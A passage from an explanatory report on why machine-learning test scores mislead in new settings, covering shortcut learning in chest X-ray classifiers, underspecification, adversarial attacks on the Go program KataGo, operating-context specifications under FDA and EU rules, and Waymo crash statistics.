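A more recent method, described in the preprint *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), doesn't need the new films. It compares a model's outputs on two X-rays of the same patient with its outputs on X-rays of two different patients. The STAMP score is 1 minus the average squared difference for the same patient divided by the average squared difference for different patients. If these are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. The idea is that a good model should respond to the patient's condition and not to how the patient was lying or how the technician set the machine.

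For 44 chest X-ray models, the STAMP score ranked accuracy on three outside collections with correlations of 0.84 to 0.86. Its average correlation over four collections was 0.715, compared with 0.380 for ATC and 0.320 for the agreement method, even though both of those used the new films. The models' ordinary AUROC on labelled films from the original source, which developers nearly always have already, did just as well, with an average correlation of 0.727.

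STAMP seems to add information to the ordinary score. It partly predicted which models would do better or worse than expected from their ordinary scores, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51. Among 27 models for everyday photographs, it also predicted accuracy on new data after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for ImageNet accuracy. Using both scores may therefore work better than using either alone.

The fourth X-ray collection tested only for pneumonia. On that collection, STAMP's correlation was 0.311 and the ordinary score's was 0.291. Both scores were averaged over as many as 14 conditions, so a model that did well overall did not necessarily detect pneumonia well. Calculating STAMP from the pneumonia outputs alone raised its correlation to 0.663.

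### Animals in new places

Camera traps take a photograph when something moves, leaving biologists with millions of images to sort. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained one network to recognise 58 species or groups of species, and another to detect only whether a photograph contained an animal. They used about three million images from 18 studies in ten American states. They tested on a random tenth of the images, so the training and test images came from the same studies.

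| Test images | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the 18 studies | Species | 96.8% |
| Saskatchewan, Canada | Species | 91.3% |
| Caltech collection, United States | Species | 56.2% |
| ENA24 collection, United States | Species | 50.7% |
| Missouri, United States | Species | 36.3% |
| Held-out images from the 18 studies | Animal or empty | 97.3% |
| Serengeti, Tanzania | Animal or empty | 94.1% |
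| Wellington, New Zealand | Animal or empty | 93.9% |
| Karoo, South Africa | Animal or empty | 90.6% |

The two networks scored almost the same on images from the places where they were trained. On images from new places, one lost between 3 and 7 points on other continents, while the species network lost between 5 and 60 points within North America. Distance does not explain the losses, since the species network did best in Canada and worst in Missouri. Tabak and colleagues suspect that differences in background are responsible, because networks of this kind process the whole photograph, including the vegetation behind the animal. Consistent with this, accuracy on new places rose when they trained on more of the 18 studies.

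In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite the fall from about 97% to about 36% as evidence that test scores rarely support claims about new settings. They argue that distance, angle, background and other species can combine in too many ways for any test set to cover. They conclude that most current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses.

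The Missouri figure is the worst of four, and the species network kept most of its accuracy in Saskatchewan. But the wide range of results supports their argument better than the Missouri figure alone, because nobody could have predicted from the 96.8% score which of the four to expect. Their conclusion is also compatible with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar and new data, including one for camera traps, because a score can be a good guide to which of two models will do better in a new place without showing how well either will do.

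They make a similar case about diagnostic imaging. In one study they cite, accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how well networks for skin lesions and brain scans withstood adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause errors. In another, which covered six medical datasets, models that did better on data from other distributions were no better at detecting their own mistakes on familiar data. Robustness and self-checking therefore need to be tested separately. Murray warns in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think* that a failing system can still seem very confident. She and O'Shea-Wheller recommend tools that let biologists test a model on their own labelled images before adopting it.

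General-purpose models have a related weakness. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species found in Colombia and compared its accuracy with the number of public photographs of each species. For species with few public photographs (the 10th percentile), estimated accuracy was 41% for mammals but only 6% to 12% for most other groups. The instructions required the model to name a species even when it was unsure, so it would probably make fewer false identifications if it were allowed to decline.

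### Enzymes whose function nobody knows

Correct answers were available for the wildlife cameras, but some systems are most useful where correct answers are not. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and biologists classify their functions with code numbers. The database UniProt lists codes for more than 22 million enzymes, but the function of many others is unknown.

Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, describes a neural network that researchers trained on the known enzymes. It did well on a held-out test set, although later checks suggested there may have been leakage. The researchers then used it to predict the functions of about 450 enzymes that they took to be uncharacterised, mostly from *E. coli*. They tested three of these predictions in the laboratory, reported that all three were correct, and published the work in Nature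 Communications.

The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of the three, yciO, more than ten years earlier. The network had predicted that it had the same function as a related gene, TsaC. Her experiments had shown that *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it has plenty of yciO, so yciO cannot be doing the same job. The activity that the laboratory test had detected was more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's.

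She and her colleagues then checked the rest and found that 135 predictions were not new, because UniProt already listed them. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions implausibly often, as many as 12 times in one bacterium. Other predictions contradicted basic biology. For example, the network labeled one enzyme as a producer of mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not make.

The test set could not have revealed this problem because it contained only enzymes whose functions were already known. Enzymes that remain unexplained after decades of study are not a random sample of enzymes, and their true functions may not be among the codes the network can output. Thomas says machine learning can help extend known functions to enzymes of the same family, but a network that learns from existing labels cannot, by design, discover new functions.

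The laboratory tests sampled the right distribution, but there were too few of them. Even three correct predictions out of three would not have ruled out a high error rate, because a system that is wrong 63% of the time would get all three right about one time in 20.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters face a similar problem with record-breaking storms, which by definition are missing from past data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied this problem using FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast from past global weather. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five categories. They tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

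The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall, but the one trained without strong cyclones predicted that the Category 5 storms would be much weaker than they were. It was trained on many weaker cyclones but did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. Since the strongest storms make up a tiny part of the world's weather, the average score did not reveal this failure.

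In other versions, the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions did show some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly encode location and the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Apparently the network needed examples of very strong storms, but they could come from a different ocean.

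## Why do high-scoring systems fail on cases that look easy?

The weather network failed on extreme storms, but other systems with excellent scores fail on cases that a child could handle or a radiologist would diagnose at a glance. An obvious shadow or a nearly finished puzzle makes a case easy for a person, but it may not affect how the system reaches its answer.

### A puzzle one move from its solution

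In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a neural network of the kind behind ChatGPT to solve it, using a conventional program's solutions to a million random boards. The network solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

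Bhatia then gave the network a board that was one move from its solution. It made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence did not indicate an error.

The system fails on easy boards because a shuffled board is almost never close to solved. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so a training set of a million boards would contain 0.3 of them on average, and a test set of 3,000 would contain 0.001. The 99.9% score is correct for random boards, but it is no evidence of how the system does on easy ones, which people meet every time they are about to finish a puzzle. Bhatia points out that human learners fail on the hard boards instead.

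### How a shortcut beats the real signs

A high-scoring system can fail on a case that looks easy because the input is rare or because the system relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings, so a system can use one and still get common cases right.

Suppose half the X-rays a hospital supplies for training show pneumonia. The hospital sends most of its sickest patients to one scanner, which prints a marking in the corner of each X-ray. The marking matches the diagnosis on 95% of the X-rays. The visible signs of disease match the diagnosis on only 90%, because some shadows are faint and some other conditions look similar. A learning algorithm that can use only one of these features will rely on the marking, because it produces half as many errors.

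At a second hospital, half the films carry the same marking, but it is unrelated to the disease. The visible signs are as reliable as before.

| Feature the classifier uses | Accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner marking | 95% | 50% |
| Visible signs of disease | 90% | 90% |

The classifier that uses the marking scores higher on the first hospital's test, even though it is the worse of the two. At the second hospital, it does no better than chance and makes errors that would baffle a radiologist. For example, it would clear a patient with unmistakable pneumonia because the film had no marking.

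Letting the algorithm use both features does not help. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 14% of the training hospital's films, made up of 9.5% where the marking is right and 4.5% where the signs are right. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the marking whenever they disagree, which is the same as ignoring the signs.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found something close to this in real X-rays. Their study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

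A network trained on chest X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher figure came from telling the two hospitals apart. In the combined collection, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, therefore had an AUROC of 0.861.

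When Zech and colleagues tested the network on one hospital at a time, it could no longer raise its score by recognizing which hospital an image came from. Its AUROC was then 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, the two hospitals that supplied its training data. Neither score was higher than its score in Indiana, so the misleading result was the 0.931 it got on the two hospitals combined.

A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify where a film came from was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. The metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left or right looked different from hospital to hospital. But the network hardly needed the token, because most regions of an NIH film were enough by themselves to identify the source.

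To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every collection, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
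| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on films from the hospitals it was trained on. That rise is well established. The decline in its score on the Indiana films is less certain, because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. Networks trained on films from just one hospital also did slightly worse on the Indiana films than on films from that hospital, but the difference could have been due to chance.

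A network can learn shortcuts even from a single hospital's data. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

Some shortcuts would even work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A classifier that detects tubes could pass a test and still miss untreated patients, who need it most.

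### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Many early COVID-19 classifiers learned from two separate collections, one containing only patients with the disease and the other only patients without it. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 films, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH films. For the second, they took both kinds of film from one region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out films from the same dataset, but 0.76 or less on films from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so about half of their advantage over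 guessing disappeared, even for the networks trained on films from one region.

The researchers then edited films to find out which features mattered. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive film and a COVID-negative one. This raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative film from about one in a million to about 50%, but lowered it for the positive film only from nearly 100% to about 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. In another COVID-negative film, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the estimated odds of COVID-19 by several hundred, although they remained low.

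DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations. Simpler networks had the same weakness. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so a difference in labelling does not explain it.

The researchers concluded that less than half of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. The networks lost half of their performance on the other dataset, and part of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. The evidence for these shared shortcuts is weaker than the evidence from the marker experiment, because the researchers showed that networks can detect these features in new hospitals but did not show that the COVID-19 classifiers relied on them.

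The study, published in a journal in 2021, covered hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Changing the network's design made little difference, but better data made a large one. The researchers recommend that every hospital in a study contribute X-rays from patients with and without the disease, so that a model can't predict the label from the hospital.

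*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* gives some support to the emphasis on data. It describes networks that each detect one type of shortcut. The networks could separate positive from negative films by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, an early dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. A clean result covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for. For example, a network that detects differences in sharpness would miss a left-right marker.

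*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents software for finding such problems before training. According to the paper, simply collecting more films may not help, and shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs.

### Networks that differ only by chance

In the scanner marking example, the shortcut gave the highest score. If the visible signs had also agreed with the diagnosis on 95% of films, a classifier that used the signs would have tied with one that used the marking, and the developers could have ended up with either by chance. Similarly, the tumour classifiers all scored 95% at familiar hospitals but anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new one.

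In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate the idea with a standard model of epidemics. At first, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, for example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the early data as well as β = 1.2 with D = 1. But with the first pair of values, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second only about 1.5%.

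D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network design, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the network's initial settings. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same version already trained on a bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

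| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more on pixelated ones. There, a copy one standard deviation above the average scored about 22%, and a copy one standard deviation below it scored about 17%. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was little or no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

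Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but not the much larger fall from 76% to 20%, which affected all of them. The result is also compatible with the straight-line relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on old and new data. Their models ranged from poor to excellent, while these copies had almost identical scores, so they differed too little in skill to show that relationship.

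Random seeds also mattered in a medical system. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. There were fewer images from the new camera, but that does not easily explain the whole difference. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in calibration on the new one.

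A hospital that tests one copy of a classifier on its own films should therefore install that same copy. If the developers later retrain it with the same data and code, the new copy may do worse on the hospital's films even if its score on the old test set is unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each property that users need. They also found that some copies did better under stress than others with the same ordinary test score, so improving behaviour under stress need not lower that score.

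### Drugs that stay in a ruined pocket

Researchers can also find out what a system relies on by altering an input in a way that should change the answer. Chemists have applied this test to the successors of the original AlphaFold. Many medicines are small molecules that work by binding to a pocket in a protein. "Co-folding" models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of the protein and the position of the small molecule together. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of the molecules in a standard benchmark within 2 ångströms (about the size of an atom) of their true position.

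In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four co-folding models on CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three altered versions of the protein, each with the 11 amino acids that touch ATP replaced. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

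| Replacement | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four place ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | All four keep it there in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep it entirely in the pocket, and two shift it |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four keep it in the pocket |

Several predictions were physically impossible because protein atoms overlapped with ATP atoms. The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models than the others, because ATP often stayed bound in the simulations. It can still bind to the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks the pocket.

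ATP bound to CDK2 was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. The researchers repeated the test on MEK1, a protein bound to a drug-like molecule in a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four again kept the molecule in nearly the same place after every change, and the fourth had not placed it correctly even before the changes. The researchers then altered the pockets of 285 proteins and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. With every replacement they tried, more than half of the molecules it had placed correctly stayed within 2 ångströms of the original position. The model's confidence score was little help in identifying the failures.

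Changing the small molecule gave more mixed results. Positive charges in the pocket attract ATP, which has a strong negative charge. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with a positively charged one, the simulations showed no binding in the original position, but all four models still put the molecule in nearly the same place. As the researchers added more positive charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the molecule out of the pocket, while the other two models' predictions hardly changed.

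The models made opposite errors with glucose. The researchers added methyl groups, small clusters of atoms, to block the bonds that hold glucose in place. Chai-1 moved glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group was added, although simulations still gave an 81% probability of binding. Boltz-1 kept glucose close to its original site even after the last one was added, when the simulated probability was zero.

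Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models identify the family a protein belongs to and place the molecule where that family usually binds it. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of these models receive the sequences of related proteins and the known structures of similar ones. Changing 11 amino acids probably leaves this extra information the same, so most of the input still matches a protein that binds ATP.

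That method often works well for natural proteins, which is why the benchmark scores are high. No known organism needs a version of CDK2 with 11 phenylalanines in its pocket, so a biologist who studies ordinary proteins can reasonably regard the test as artificial. The result matters more to protein engineers, who change amino acids on purpose, and to chemists who want to know whether a small modification would stop a drug from binding. Masters and colleagues recommend checking the predictions with simulations or experiments.

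### Beating a superhuman Go program

Researchers designed the altered proteins by reasoning about what ought to fool the models. In a game, another program can search for such weaknesses automatically. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2022, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and in theory an idealised form of this training leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

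In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The new program started from random settings and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could not read KataGo's internal numbers, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. Because a beginner would lose every game against the full version of KataGo, training began with early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as the new program improved.

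The first successful opponent won on a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so it could no longer lose this way, and trained a new opponent against the patched version.

The new opponent won through ordinary play, by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole group, which KataGo failed to protect in time. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The paper's summary gives a win rate above 97% against KataGo at superhuman settings, though in the detailed results the rate depends on how many positions KataGo examined before each move.

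| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | None beyond the current one | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining more positions helped it against a program trained to exploit its weaknesses, but it lost most of those games even at 10 million positions per move.

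The opponent is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals who would easily beat those amateurs. No single scale of playing strength can represent these results, because it would have to rank KataGo above the amateurs, the amateurs above the opponent, and the opponent above KataGo. KataGo's high rating summarises its results against players who were trying to play good Go.

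Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the strategy and consistently beat superhuman Go programs with it, without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other leading programs that the opponent had never trained against. Training KataGo on games against the opponent did not remove the underlying weakness.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up paper, tested three kinds of defence. One replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional design. The defences were meant to produce a program that would not make mistakes a human could easily correct, and that nobody could reliably beat by training an opponent with little compute.

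Go should be a favourable case for such defences. The programs normally play far above human level, and the game is adversarial by nature, so playing well and resisting exploitation should not conflict. Yet when researchers trained the attacker further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, it beat a defended program that had withstood the original attack. Its new strategy was a slight variation of the old one.

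These experiments can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that none is left. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate how well the best possible attack on KataGo would do. KataGo's results against a successful opponent show only that its worst case is at least that bad.

### When rare failures are acceptable

An opponent who knows how to produce these positions can win most games against KataGo, but the positions almost never arise in ordinary play because no sensible player sets out to build such a ring. KataGo's record against normal opponents therefore remains an accurate guide to its results against them. If the fatal positions came up in one ordinary game in 100,000, they would lower its average win rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point.

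The reply is good enough for a player who uses KataGo to review club games or as a practice partner, because nobody is trying to find its weaknesses and an occasional blunder does little harm. It is not good enough for an online tournament with prize money, or for a filter for abusive comments, where a user can keep rewording an insult until it gets through. In these cases, the people who supply the inputs have a reason to look for ones that make the system fail, and they can reuse any they find.

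Even when no opponent is trying to cause it, a rare failure can matter if it does enough harm, and the claim that it is rare needs evidence. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fatal position occurs in fewer than one game in 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary games without one.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can fail often even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a marking that identifies one hospital's own scanner. The marking misleads the classifier on only 5% of films at that hospital, but on half of the films at a second hospital.

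## What does a stated operating context add?

A hospital that buys the invented X-ray classifier cannot tell from its score whether the classifier relies on one scanner's marking, but it can ask the developers to state which patients, machines and users the classifier is for. Engineers of driverless cars, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European Union law each have their own form of this statement. Such a statement rules out some settings where a score would be misleading. But it does not give the input distribution, and a system can fail even when used well within the conditions its makers listed.

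### Three ways to write the context down

The operational design domain of a driving system is the conditions in which its engineers designed it to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The conditions can restrict the weather, place and time of day, or require certain road or traffic features, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

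SAE also grades driving systems by level. A Level 4 system, such as the one in the taxis of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, does all the driving without human supervision under the conditions listed in its operational design domain. A Level 5 system would need no such list because it could drive anywhere, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

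For medical devices, the FDA distinguishes the intended use, which is the device's general purpose, from the indications for use, which name the disease or condition and the patients it is meant for. A company that wants to market its device for other patients generally needs new evidence and a new authorisation, but a doctor may use the device on them anyway.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Sales material counts as evidence of that purpose, along with the instructions and technical documentation, so a company cannot limit the intended purpose by writing narrow instructions while advertising a wider use. Article 3 also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with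 other systems. For example, if a hospital buys a classifier as a second opinion and tired night staff begin to rely on it alone, the developers would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen this.

Article 15 of the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy and the metrics used. Under Article 13, they must also state any known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs on particular groups of people. If the X-ray classifier counted as high-risk, instructions that gave only the 94% would be hard to defend once the developers knew that it misread 60 of 100 portable films. But neither article prescribes a margin of error or a minimum number of test cases, so the instructions could report 94% without showing whether it came from 50 films or 2,000.

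These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

### One specification, clause by clause

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). It was the first such device to give a screening result without a specialist's interpretation. Its indications for use contained five conditions.

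| Condition | What it permits | What it excludes | Who has to notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers use it | A family doctor's staff can run it | Patients who test themselves at home | The clinic |
| It detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy | One answer about one disease | Glaucoma, tumours and all other eye diseases | The doctor, because the program has no output for them |
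| The patient is an adult with diagnosed diabetes | Routine screening of such adults | Children and people without diabetes | The clinic |
| Nobody has diagnosed retinopathy in the patient before | A search for new disease | Follow-up of known disease | The clinic, from the patient's records |
| The photographs come from a Topcon NW400 camera | One model of camera | Every other camera | The clinic |

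The program checks whether the photographs are good enough and gives no result if they are not. Otherwise it recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. The FDA also warned against using it during pregnancy, when the disease can progress very quickly. A retinal photograph does not show whether a patient is pregnant, so the staff have to ask.

The evidence matched the stated context fairly well. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care sites, the program correctly classified 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. If the trial had taken place in eye hospitals, justifying the same indications would also have required an argument that patients in family practices are similar.

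Unlike a system used in a clinic, a driverless taxi has no staff to check its operating conditions. Guidance from the University of York therefore asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. If the developers cannot show this, they may have to narrow the conditions.

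Some exits from a stated operating context are easy to detect. A vehicle limited to a mapped area, for example, can compare its position with the map. Standardland's other example is a system for low-speed freeway traffic that requires good lane markings and no construction. To detect a closed lane, this system must recognise cones, signs and barriers, which is a classification task with its own error rate. The safety of the stated limit therefore depends on how well the classifier works in conditions just outside that limit.

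### A list of conditions is not a distribution

Suppose a shuttle is limited to driving in daylight at up to 25 mph. It mishandles 1% of its encounters with stopped school buses, and makes one other serious error per million miles. In a town where it meets 10 stopped school buses per million miles, it makes about 1.1 serious errors over that distance. In a town where it meets 1,000, it makes about 11. Both towns satisfy the stated operating conditions, but the shuttle's serious error rate is ten times as high in the second.

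Real cities differ in this way for human drivers. According to Waymo, people driving passenger vehicles have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, on the kinds of street where its taxis operate. The taxis' rates are much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.56. Their highest rate, 0.86, is in Los Angeles, where the human rate is 2.49. So the hardest cities for people are not necessarily the hardest for the software.

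The gap between Waymo's rates in Los Angeles and Phoenix is based on about 58 crashes in Los Angeles and 52 in Phoenix. If these were the only two cities, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. But five cities make ten pairs, and chance is much more likely to make the largest of ten gaps that big.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles that its taxis drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes the data and takes its methods from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

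The researchers base the human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. They raise the injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. They then weight each part of a city by Waymo's mileage there, as in importance weighting. Crashes count regardless of who caused them.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
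|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts (about 183, 80 and 3), assuming the human rates are exact. The last interval is wide because it is based on only three crashes, though human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

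The benchmark also contains errors. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would still be about 74%. The researchers could not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the comparison provides no evidence about driving in snow.

Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the result mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo's best reply is a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo's taxis had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

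That weakens the objection about old cars but leaves the one about distracted drivers. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing its current drivers would reduce injuries. Waymo would need a different benchmark to claim that the software drives better than a careful person.

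The independent IIHS study supports the overall result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, so random variation alone gives it an uncertainty range of roughly 59% to 75%.

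The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. In Waymo's own data, the reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco, larger than in Phoenix. The two results are compatible because they cover different crashes and periods, but they differ on which of the two cities had the larger reduction. The IIHS researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage, so the study is evidence about Waymo and not about driverless cars in general.

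### Deaths are too rare to compare

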